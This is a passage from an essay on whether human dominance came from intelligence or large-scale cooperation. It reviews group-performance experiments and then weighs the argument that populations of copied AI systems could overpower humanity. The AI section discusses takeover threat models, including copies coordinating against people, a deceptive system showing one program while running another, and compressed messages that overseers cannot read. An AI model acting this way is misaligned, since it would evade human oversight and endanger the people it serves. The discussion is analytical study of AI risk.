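Climate explains the timing well, unlike a sudden improvement in brains, which would have had to happen on several continents at about the same time. But a good climate wasn't enough, because *Homo sapiens* didn't start farming in the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago, which was also fairly stable. People then may have lacked the knowledge or numbers, or, if the change in brain shape mattered, some mental ability. Even in the Holocene, the first states took about another 6,000 years to form, so something had to develop more slowly than the climate changed.

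### What preceded large states

Institutions may have been that slower development. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues compared 414 societies from 30 regions using Seshat, a database in which historians and archaeologists record features of past societies century by century. They combined 51 features into nine measures, such as population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. A single scale of complexity accounted for about three-quarters of the differences among the societies, so societies with large populations usually also had writing, officials and other features of complexity. This suggests that institutions for governing strangers developed in similar ways around the world, but it doesn't show what caused them.

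In 2022, Turchin and colleagues tested 17 possible causes of social complexity, taken from rival theories, to see which predicted how complex a society would later become, given how complex it already was. The best explanation combined productive farming with new military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons. This is what one would expect from cultural group selection through war, since a society with mounted neighbours had to organise a larger army or risk conquest. However, well-organised societies are also better at raising horses and producing iron, so complexity may also have led to the technology. Checking which came first reduces this problem but can't remove it when the dates are uncertain by a century or more.

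The Seshat team also tested whether belief in punishing gods helped large societies form. Such a belief could solve the second-order free-rider problem, because people who expect a god to punish cheats have less need to confront the cheats themselves. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that moralising gods usually appeared only after societies had become large, often with more than a million people.

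The finding depended on a mistake in handling missing data. For about 60% of the observations, nobody knew whether people had believed in moralising gods, and the analysis counted them all as "no". Because societies without writing left little evidence of their beliefs, this could have made moralising gods seem to appear later than they did. Bret Beheim and colleagues pointed out the problem, and the Seshat team retracted the paper in 2021.

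The team published new analyses with revised data in 2022. They again found that belief in moralising gods tended to follow large increases in complexity, but concluded that neither caused the other and that war and productive farming had encouraged both. This is more credible than the original result, but it still relies on researchers' judgements about beliefs that people never wrote down. The findings on cavalry and farming are more reliable because horse bones and grain survive as physical evidence.

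### What an unchanged brain can explain

A constant cause can explain why one thing grew and another didn't, though not why growth sped up at a particular time. At a constant 0.1% annual interest rate, a bank balance would grow about 160,000-fold in 12,000 years, roughly as much as human output did, while a balance earning no interest would stay the same.

In Kremer's model, technology improves at a rate proportional to both population and inventiveness. Suppose chimpanzees were one-hundredth as inventive as people and started with a tenth of the population. Their technology would improve a thousand times more slowly, so progress that took humans 12,000 years would take chimpanzees 12 million, about twice the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Henrich's model instead has a minimum population for keeping a technique. A species that copied a technique badly enough to have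 an α/β of 15 would need about 1.8 million learners, thousands of times as many as live in even the largest chimpanzee community.

Human brains have changed little since the last ice age, which is strong evidence against the idea that people became more powerful because they became cleverer. But it does little to rule out intelligence as the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees lived through the same change of climate and didn't start farming, so the people of 12,000 years ago must already have differed from them in some way.

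Individual intelligence need not explain this difference, but the argument is no reason to prefer shared intentionality either. According to Tomasello, people could form cultural groups with common norms about 150,000 years ago, so 140,000 years of slow progress count as much against an inherited ability to cooperate as against intelligence. During the Holocene, population, knowledge, and the institutions that let strangers work together all grew. Unlike an inherited ability alone, these could build on earlier gains.

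If people crossed a threshold long before the Holocene, there should be signs of slow and fragile progress before farming, and there are some. In southern Africa more than 70,000 years ago, people made shell beads, engraved pieces of ochre and shaped fine stone points, but some of these techniques later disappeared for thousands of years. Small, scattered groups could have lost them, as the Tasmanians may have lost sewing, although changes in climate or in what people needed could also explain the loss.

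## How much groups outperform individuals

Population, knowledge and institutions grew together in the historical record, so it is hard to tell how much people gained from working with others. In experiments, researchers can control how many people work on a problem and whether they may talk. The advantage they find depends heavily on what they compare the group with.

### Three baselines

Suppose three people work alone on the same set of word puzzles and solve 4, 6 and 11 of them, while three similar people work together and solve 9. The group did better than the average individual, who solved 7, but worse than the best. If the three individuals solved 14 different puzzles between them, the group also did worse than the same number of people working apart.

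Psychologists call it weak synergy when a group outperforms its average member and strong synergy when it outperforms its best member. They usually take the individual scores from a "nominal group", a set of people who worked alone and whom researchers group only for the analysis.

The best member becomes harder to beat as groups grow. Among three people picked at random, the highest IQ averages about 113, and among six it averages about 119. A group of six could do better than a group of three and still lose to its best member. But often nobody knows who the best member is until the work is finished, so working as a group may still help even if the group only matches its best member.

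The psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for how far a group falls short of what its members' abilities would allow. That potential depends on the type of task. *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022), a study of personality in teams, summarises the classification of tasks that Steiner published in 1972. On an additive task, such as a tug of war, the members' efforts add up. On a disjunctive task, such as proving a theorem, the group succeeds if any one member does. On a conjunctive task, such as running an assembly line, the group does only as well as its weakest member allows.

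If each of three people has a 30% chance of proving a theorem alone, the chance that at least one of them will prove it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A group of three that succeeds half the time beats its average member by 20 percentage points, but process loss has lowered its chances by 16 points, perhaps because members sometimes talk each other out of the right idea.

Process loss can come from poor coordination or weaker motivation. More than a century ago, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that eight men pulling a rope together managed only about half the combined force of their separate pulls. They may just have pulled at slightly different moments. But in 1974, Alan Ingham and colleagues blindfolded people and let them believe that others were pulling behind them. The blindfolded people pulled less hard than when they knew they were alone, even though they had nobody to coordinate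 with.

### Averaging estimates

A group can also gain accuracy without discussion by averaging its members' estimates. Some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. The errors cancel less when people tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose *n* judges are equally accurate, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the error variance of the average:

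σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

With *m* independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Number of judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1 |

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.1, the average of a hundred judges is about as accurate as the average of nine independent ones, and adding another 900 judges helps less than adding one more independent judge. If a single judge is typically off by 10%, the average of a hundred judges will be off by about 1% if their errors are independent, but by about 3.3% if the correlation is 0.1. When the correlation is *r*, a group of any size is never more accurate than 1/*r* independent judges.

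Identical judges all make the same error, so their errors have a correlation of 1 and averaging doesn't reduce them. Such judges could still be useful for work they can divide up, since two identical diggers dig twice as much ditch as one. The same would apply to copies of one AI system.

When people vote instead of averaging, shared information can make a large group worse than a small one. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) models groups whose members have several cues, some of which are the same for everyone. Accuracy kept rising with group size in only a minority of the modeled environments.

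Suppose villagers vote on which of two paths is safe. Everyone has heard the same rumour, which is right 70% of the time. Each villager has a 55% chance of following the rumour, and otherwise relies on a private observation that is right 80% of the time. One villager alone is right 74.5% of the time, and a majority of three is right 77% of the time. A crowd of thousands is right only 70% of the time, because the villagers who follow the rumour always make up a majority, whereas in a group of three they are sometimes outnumbered by chance.

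### Answers that people can check

Some of the best evidence for strong synergy comes from letters-to-numbers problems. Ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. The solvers propose a sum in letters, learn the answer in letters, and try to work out the whole code in as few rounds as possible. For example, if A + A equals A, A must be 0.

Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave these problems to 760 students, who worked alone or in groups of two to five. ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems* reports that groups of three, four and five did better than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs only did as well as the better of two individuals. The Psychologist reports that groups also used more sophisticated equations, and that groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. In *When Three Heads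 Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006), which used similar problems, groups of three also outperformed the best individuals.

Groups did less well when they had to discover a rule from examples. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four matched the best of four individuals at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only the second-best at finding the correct one. This is probably because a wrong digit in a code soon produces a contradiction that everyone can see, whereas several rules may fit the same examples. Someone who has found the right rule can't prove it to the others, and they may outvote her.

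### When the task gets harder

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, varied the difficulty of a task while keeping everything else the same. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and rules limited who could live near whom. The easiest problems had six students, four rooms and two rules, and the hardest had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

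First, 1,200 people solved some of these problems alone so that the researchers could identify the strongest individuals. Of these, 828 then took part in the main experiment, either alone or in groups of three that communicated by text chat. Groups produced better solutions than the average individual but slightly worse ones than the individual with the highest earlier score. On the hardest problems, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and had the highest efficiency, defined as solution quality divided by time taken. On the easiest problems, they were less efficient than the strongest individuals.

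The computer recorded the time of every move, so the researchers could see where groups lost time. After finding their best solution, groups kept exploring longer than individuals did, and then took longer to agree to submit. These losses were about the same for easy and hard problems, but the time groups saved in finding a good solution grew with difficulty. Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

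The efficiency measure is based on elapsed time, not total labour. If one person reaches 85% of the maximum score in six minutes and a group of three does so in four, the group is 50% more efficient by this measure, even though it used twelve minutes of labour instead of six. The group is the better choice for a single urgent problem, but with hundreds of problems, giving each person a separate one would probably get more done.

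Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, used the same task and found the opposite pattern: working together helped on easy problems and hurt on hard ones. Group members could see and hear each other online, which may have added distractions. The study tested only 85 people instead of the planned 152, so there were seven groups for each level of difficulty. Its hard problems, with eight students and eight rules, were also much easier than the hardest ones in the earlier experiment. The result is a reason to be cautious about how complexity affects group performance, but it doesn't outweigh an experiment with 196 groups.

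Room assignment is also only one task. *The Task Space* reports a much broader experiment in which 1,231 people did 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions, but beat the best individual in only 26%. Compared with the best individual, they ranged from three times worse to 60% better.

Groups tended to do best when people could verify an answer or divide up the work. They did well at unscrambling words, for instance, but had no advantage at hitting moving targets in the game Whac-A-Mole, and did relatively worse as that game got harder. Groups also did well at some creative tasks, although earlier research had found that people who brainstorm together produce fewer ideas than the same people working apart. The results differ because the earlier research compared groups with the combined output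 of people working apart, rather than with the best individual. In a task about ways of categorising food, groups had 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, but three people working apart could have had up to three times as many if their ideas didn't overlap.

### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern "general intelligence". Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor, which they call *c*, in groups. They tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, judging a moral problem, planning a shopping trip and typing. Then they played draughts against a computer. The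 second study used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first study, the first factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, and a group's *c* correlated at 0.52 with its performance at draughts. What predicted *c* was surprising:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
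| Average intelligence of its members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of its cleverest member | 0.19 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Unequal turn-taking in conversation | −0.41 |

The researchers measured social sensitivity with a test in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of their eyes. Women scored higher, which seemed to explain most of the effect of having more women in a group. If these correlations are reliable, the skills people use to cooperate matter more to a group than how well its members reason alone, much as the cooperation account would predict.

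The 43% is less impressive than it sounds. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.28, so performance on one typically accounted for about 8% of the variance in another. If five tasks all correlate at 0.28, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%, of the total variance, and it would account for 20% even if the tasks were unrelated. A few groups that made no effort could also have produced positive correlations by doing badly at everything.

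Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and questioned whether the collective intelligence factor exists. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé said that group dynamics are too complex for a single factor to predict, and that leadership, communication and decision-making skill all matter. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. The factor may also depend on how groups communicate. LSE Business Review's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes research that used four tasks, which the researchers had first tested on individuals to make sure that intelligence affected performance.

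Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed the claim that members' own intelligence matters little. In three studies with 312 people, published in 2017, they found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group performance. They found no support for effects of turn-taking or the proportion of women. The first study by Woolley and colleagues is also compatible with a larger role for IQ, because with only 40 groups, a measured correlation of 0.19 could easily reflect a true one anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.5.

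Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. This is the best evidence for the factor, and it largely answers the worry about small samples. But Woolley and Malone, who first proposed the factor, co-wrote the paper, so a replication of this size by sceptics would be more convincing. How much IQ matters by comparison remains uncertain, partly because reasoning puzzles favour clever members more than a negotiation does.

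Settling this dispute would not show how much groups outperform individuals, because a general factor describes differences between groups. Some groups could consistently do better than others even if every group did worse than its own best member.

### Innovation over laboratory generations

Most of these experiments give a group one attempt at each problem. Henrich's account of Tasmania depends on a slower process, in which skills improve or decay as people copy one another. Several experiments have reproduced this process on a small scale.

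In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or 16. The players watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead, which was simple, and a fishing net, which took many more steps. In each round they chose one to make and could then look at how others had done it. As Henrich's model predicts, larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, made improvements more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

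In two experiments published in 2014, Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and other colleagues varied how many teachers each learner had. In the first, learners tried to reproduce an image with unfamiliar editing software, then passed on instructions and their results to the next "generation". Some learned from one predecessor and others from five. After ten generations, even the least skilled learner with five teachers outperformed the most skilled learner with one. In the second experiment, an expert taught the first generation to tie climbing knots. Skill declined in later generations, but less among learners with five teachers. Contact between people can thus help preserve a skill without anyone becoming more intelligent.

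Groups sometimes do better when their members have less contact. In a 2016 experiment by Derex and Boyd, players combined ingredients to make a virtual medicine, and the best medicines combined discoveries from more than one line of development. When everyone could see everyone's results, players copied the most successful person and abandoned the alternatives. Other groups were split into subgroups with occasional contact. Their subgroups pursued different lines and later combined them, and only these groups found the most complex medicines.

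Copying had made the players' attempts alike, just as a shared rumour makes judges' errors alike. But the researchers had designed the game to reward variety, and full contact would probably have been faster on a task with only one good line of development. It is unclear how often real technologies resemble this game. Forager bands are also partly connected when people move between them, so this way of life may have helped people innovate even though each band was small.

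### Explorers without local knowledge

Expeditions that ran out of supplies are a rough natural test of what capable adults can do without local knowledge. Henrich describes a party of 27 Americans under Isaac Strain, who set off in 1854 to look for a canal route across Panama and ignored advice from the indigenous Cuna. The men were experienced frontiersmen, but they soon ran short of food. When their fishhook broke, they couldn't make another that worked, and they failed to make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used. They ate toxic plants and a poisonous toad. Separated parties fired guns to signal each other, but the high-pitched sound didn't carry through the forest as Cuna drums did. Six men died before a British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest.

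European expeditions failed in similar ways. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived. They had been eating nardoo, a local fern, probably without first making it safe to eat. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. All 129 men of John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition died after ice trapped their ships in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters in the same region, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and survived.

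Henrich concludes that human survival depends on accumulated culture more than on individual brainpower. He adds that Strain's men would have lost a survival contest to monkeys with much smaller brains. The monkeys are a poor comparison, because natural selection has given them bodies suited to living in trees and eating what grows there. The comparison with local people is better, but several things confound it:

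- Writers tell these stories because they ended badly. Explorers who coped with unfamiliar country attract less attention.
- Many of the men were already ill or exhausted when they began to forage, while local people had homes, stores, tools and relatives.
- Franklin had 129 men to feed and Amundsen's crew numbered seven, so the difference between them wasn't only in what they had learned.
- Local people had practised since childhood. Some of their advantage was skill, which a stranger could not have acquired quickly even from a willing teacher.

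A fairer test would compare Strain's men with equally healthy foragers from another region, who also lacked local knowledge but were used to living off the land. If the foragers did well, general foraging experience would explain more of the difference than knowledge of that particular forest.

Despite these problems, the expeditions are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't replace a body of techniques within a few months. They don't show that cooperation can replace one either, since Strain's men failed even though Henrich describes them as highly motivated and quite cooperative. Cooperation helped when it connected people to knowledge they lacked, as it did for the British team that travelled with Cuna guides.

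### From laboratory groups to civilisations

Almaatouq and colleagues chose room assignment partly because people can do it either alone or together. A fair comparison requires such a task, but this excludes work that nobody can do alone, such as building an airliner, where cooperation presumably brings its greatest gains. The members of their groups were also strangers, with at most ten minutes for each problem. Members of a firm have years to learn who is good at what, and they can dismiss people who don't do their share and leave written procedures to their successors. Scientists can use results that are centuries old. But long-lived groups also have time to develop rivalries and outdated rules, so their process losses may be larger.

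There is no accepted scale for comparing a civilisation with a person. Scores for *c* rank groups against other groups, as IQ ranks people against other people, so neither can show that a civilisation is ten times as intelligent as a person. Comparing output works better for some purposes, but the answer depends on what one counts. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials, copying one that sold for about £4. Even with books, expert advice and other people's tools, it took him nine months and cost about £1,200, and the toaster failed within seconds of being plugged into the mains. By price, the toaster industry outperformed him by about 300 to one. Counting slices of toast gives no ratio, because he made none.

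## The case that AI populations would gain the human advantage

One person with books and expert advice couldn't make a working toaster, and one AI system might achieve just as little if it had to do everything alone. But developers can run many copies of a system once they have trained it. If people became powerful by working together in large numbers, a population of AI systems might do the same, and humans might then be in the position chimpanzees are in now.

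The argument has five steps:

1. Humans came to dominate other species because they cooperated on a large scale. No individual human could have done it.
2. At some point, a single AI system will be about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.
3. Developers can copy such a system, pass on to every copy what some copies learn, let them exchange information much faster than people talk, and give each one a role.
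4. The copies could therefore cooperate more closely, and in larger numbers, than people can.
5. Such a population would have an advantage over humans like the one humans have over chimpanzees.

The argument needs its second step to explain why ants, which cooperate in enormous numbers, don't control other species. The first step is stronger than it needs to be. Someone who thinks human dominance required both intelligence and cooperation can still accept the conclusion, since these AI systems would have both.

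### From Bostrom to Google DeepMind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. Such machines could take the form of what he calls a collective superintelligence. *Collective superintelligence*, a short reference entry, gives his definition as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Existing systems include companies and governments, so a collective superintelligence would have to outperform the best human organisations as well as individual people.

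*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, explains that a collective system can improve by adding members or organising them better, and works best on tasks that divide into parts. Digital minds would have further advantages, since copying could give them closely matching goals and some kinds could share memories. The guide also notes that human organisations are slow compared with their members. A shop assistant can stop a thief in seconds, but the company may take months to change its security procedures.

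In the essay *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo argues that the problem for chimpanzees was millions of humans who developed a culture together, not a single human clever enough to take over the world. He expects something similar with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Even if developers train only one AGI, he thinks they will want to copy it to get more work done and to let the copies share what they discover. The result would be what he calls a "collective AGI", a group of individually general systems that work together as people do.

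Each member of a collective AGI could take on various roles and might have ambitious goals of its own, unlike the parts of a single program. The group could also redesign its own procedures, which is easier than redesigning a mind. But Ngo thinks a single program has an advantage too, because parts that developers train together fit each other more closely. Similarly, he thinks a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together.

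*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats groups of AI systems as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. By its standard, a superintelligent system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do it perhaps ten times faster.

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to organise a group of AI systems. In one, the systems trade with each other in a market. In the other, a central system directs the rest. Central direction is difficult for people because a human leader can take in only so much. A chief executive who talked to each of 10,000 employees for ten minutes would need more than nine months of full-time work. An AI chief executive could hold all the conversations at once by running copies of itself, although the copies would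 still have to combine what they heard. Genewein and colleagues present the group route as plausible, but say that researchers understand little about how abilities emerge in such systems.

### How many copies could run

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to overpower them if there were enough of them. He based his example on a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumed that:

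- the first AI able to do roughly any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036,
- training it would take 10³⁰ calculations, and
- running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year each. That number of copies is equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, and by Karnofsky's count is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

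The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the computers used for training could run 317 million copies at once. Training in three months would have required computers four times as powerful, which could run nearly 1.3 billion.

The estimated number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same amount of training, there would be only about 32 million copies. He anticipated this objection, arguing that using her central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, though for a later date, because she also expected training to need more computing. A reader asked how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run the copies. Karnofsky answered that investors who had paid for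 a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked.

Karnofsky's number reflects the conditions when he calculated it. Developers now get better answers from their systems by letting them reason at length before they reply, which uses more computing per task and leaves less for additional copies. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, better algorithms and more investment together multiply the effective supply of computing by about ten each year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, enough to run 10 billion copies for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. They caution that more advanced systems may each need far more computing. Karnofsky's calculation is therefore best read as showing that a very large population is possible, and its exact size matters little to the argument.

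More copies of an AI may not produce proportionally more results. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. He concluded that extra scientists now add almost nothing, because the scientific community can't take in most of what they produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last.

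The two explanations have different implications for AI. AI systems that can read everything their colleagues write might overcome a shortage of attention, but they would face the same hard problems as human researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They argue that developers could add that many artificial researchers within hours or weeks, but that these researchers would still have to wait for experimental results.

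### The ingredients of cooperation

People cooperate by means of several abilities and practices, and AI systems don't have all of them to the same degree.

| Ingredient | Do AI systems have it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Joint goal | Might acquire it | An operator can give every copy the same task, but each must also aim to do it together with the others, and they must all know this |
| Common ground | Partly by construction | Copies share what they learned in training, but not what each has seen since |
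| Trust | Might acquire it | Copies can expect each other to behave alike in the same situation, but their situations differ |
| Norms | Might acquire them | Developers can give copies rules, but the copies must also expect each other to follow the rules and be willing to enforce them |
| Division of labour | Roles by construction, specialised skill mostly lacking | An instruction can assign a role at once, but usually to a generalist |
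| Transmission between generations | By construction for exact copying, lacking for easy merging | A copy can inherit everything its original knew, but copies that have specialised may be hard to combine |

The advantage in common ground is easiest to see in the stag hunt. Anna and Karl hunted only hares because neither was sure enough of the other. Two copies of an AI that received the same information and chose without randomness would always make the same choice. If they also knew this, neither would have to fear going after the stag alone. But hunters help each other partly by standing in different places and seeing different things, and a copy that sees different things from its partner can no longer predict the partner's choice just from its own.

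Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation in today's groups of AI systems as often superficial, because it may consist only of different instructions to the same general model. Such groups often gain from doing many things at once, rather than from the different expertise that a hospital's surgeons and pharmacists spend years acquiring. Developers could, however, train real specialists and then make as many copies as they need.

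AI systems have their clearest advantage over humans in transmitting skills. In Henrich's model of skill loss in Tasmania, perfect copying would reduce both the typical shortfall, α, and the variation between copies, β, to zero. A single copy could then preserve a skill indefinitely, but adding more copies would not improve it, because none would surpass its teacher. AI systems would need some other source of new techniques, such as copies that experiment and pass on what works.

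### Copies that want different things

If copies of an AI really shared a goal, they could avoid the free-rider problem. In the village that needs a ditch, a household that cared equally about everyone's time would give up one day to save three. It would dig whether or not the others did, so ten such households wouldn't need fines or a watchman.

But identical minds don't necessarily share a goal in this sense. Ten identical households that each want to save their own time have the same motive and still leave the ditch undug. AI systems with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can also pursue opposite goals. If one copy bargains for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, the first will try to lower the price and the second will try to raise it.

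Shulman (2010) gives the best-developed reply in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He writes about emulations, software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do its work, but much of his reasoning applies to other AI. Someone could save an emulation with suitable motives, test copies of it in staged situations, and then make as many more as they liked. Experience might gradually change what each copy wanted, so each would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh one. Copies with the same stable motives could then solve collective action problems without laws to compel them.

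Deleting a copy before its values change also deletes whatever it has learned, unless somebody saves that separately. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Shulman On Superorgs* that once copies have adapted to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their skills, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also noted that evolution and culture have long made people more loyal to their teams. If complete loyalty had no drawbacks, people would probably have more of it already, so making minds even more loyal might make them less flexible.

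An AI system might also hesitate to copy itself. *Commentary on AGI safety from first principles* argues that even two copies form a new and more powerful entity, which might endanger the original's goal because the original can't fully predict its behaviour. An AI would have to solve this problem before it could safely use copies for its own purposes.

Defenders of the argument can answer that the buyer's and seller's agents differ only in their assigned jobs. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a case may defend their profession together when someone threatens it. Whether AI systems have any lasting loyalty apart from their instructions is an empirical question, and having the same weights doesn't settle it.

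### Trusting what another system shows

People can't look into each other's minds, so they rely on reputation, contracts and courts. Some who expect AI populations to dominate argue that AI systems could trust each other far more because they could read each other's code.

A system that read its partner's code would also have to verify that the partner was running that code, since a deceptive system could show one program and run another. Even the right code may reveal little about a system's intentions when most of it consists of billions of learned numbers.

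Shulman's proposal for treaties between rival groups of emulations suggests a way to deal with the first problem. Each side would contribute members to a joint inspection team, which would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, to prevent secret codes, and would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't carry away what they had learned about the other side. This might work, but the groups would still need an institution with inspectors and rules, much like those that people use, even if easily read code made it easier to run.

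### Sharing thoughts and sharing mistakes

The argument also assumes that AI systems could share what they know almost directly. Copies with the same design can do this to some extent. Genewein and colleagues note that they can pool the small adjustments that training makes to their weights, so that each copy learns from what the others have done. But ordinary training doesn't produce systems that can use each other's internal states while they work, so engineers would have to build this ability deliberately. Recordings of another system's experience may also not be enough for learning to make decisions, because a learner who watches someone brake, for example, doesn't find out what would have happened if they hadn't.

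Developers have a commercial reason to solve these problems, and systems that can read several books in seconds can already share a lot through ordinary text. Developers might also choose to limit how much information the systems can exchange, which Ngo suggests could make a collective easier for people to understand. A reader objected that the systems would respond by compressing their messages, and a well-compressed message looks like noise to anyone who can't decode it.

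Faster communication doesn't help when every copy makes the same mistake. A thousand judges whose errors are perfectly correlated are no more accurate than one, and an argument that misleads one copy may mislead them all. Genewein and colleagues think human groups gain from diversity in ways that uniform groups can't. They consider it an open question whether copies of one language model could achieve similar gains, perhaps by starting from different instructions.

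One reply is that copies can still divide up work. Another is that developers could reduce shared errors by training the copies differently or combining models from several companies. But this would also make the systems less alike, and their likeness was the reason to expect matching goals and easy trust. A population can't fully combine the harmony of identical copies with the inventiveness of a varied society. Proponents often assume both, which probably overstates the AI advantage. Even so, a population between these extremes could cooperate better than people do.

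### Cooperating against humans

None of the five steps includes a reason for AI systems to act against people. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that AI systems worked together to overthrow humanity for some unexplained reason, and argued only that they could succeed. When a reader asked why the systems' goals would agree, he replied that there was at least a reasonably high chance of it if developers built them in very similar ways. This is some reason to expect AI systems to agree with each other, but similar training could equally make them all loyal to the people they work for.

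Ngo thinks a collective would probably pursue goals less single-mindedly than one equally intelligent system, because its members might have different goals. But he adds that competition among the members could still make it dangerous, just as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. Humans never formed an alliance against chimpanzees, and much of the harm they did was a side effect of clearing forests. AI systems that gained their power through cooperation could likewise harm humans through competition and indifference, without planning to.

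Shulman saw that copies of a saved mind with stable motives could staff an entire police force and bureaucracy, with a copy to watch each of the other residents. They could enforce a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny, depending on which mind someone chose to copy.

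## The case that cooperation weakens the argument from intelligence

Some people draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same account of human history. They argue that if people became powerful by sharing knowledge and working together, the step from chimpanzee to human is a poor guide to what a machine more intelligent than a person could do. Some mainly doubt that AI will become powerful suddenly, and others doubt that it will end up in control.

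They mean the sudden rise that Yudkowsky describes in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He expects a single AI to improve within weeks or hours until it can quickly make advances that would take humans decades.

### A gain that happened once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding attributes most of the difference between chimpanzees and people today to two steps from nothing to something, neither of which can happen again. People acquired symbolic language, which let them build up concepts and theories, and they began to improve on the tools of earlier generations. A better theory of planetary motion may give slightly more accurate predictions, but it can't repeat the change from having no physics to having some.

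In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes how this could have started. He thinks that human mental capacities aren't very different overall from those of chimpanzees, and that a person without culture wouldn't do much better than a chimpanzee. But in his account, our ancestors became somewhat better at watching others, mapping what they saw onto their own movements, and controlling their hands and voices. Eventually these modest improvements crossed a threshold, and innovations began to accumulate.

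AI systems start past that threshold, with a huge body of recorded knowledge to learn from. Early humans inherited little, so their skill at learning and the stock of things worth learning had to grow together.

Suppose a mind's ability multiplied by the knowledge it can draw on determines how much it can achieve. If people are three times as able as chimpanzees and can draw on 1,000 times as much knowledge, they can achieve 3,000 times as much. A machine three times as able as a person, with the same knowledge, can achieve only three times as much as a person. Attributing the whole factor of 3,000 to better brains would therefore lead us to expect far too much of the machine.

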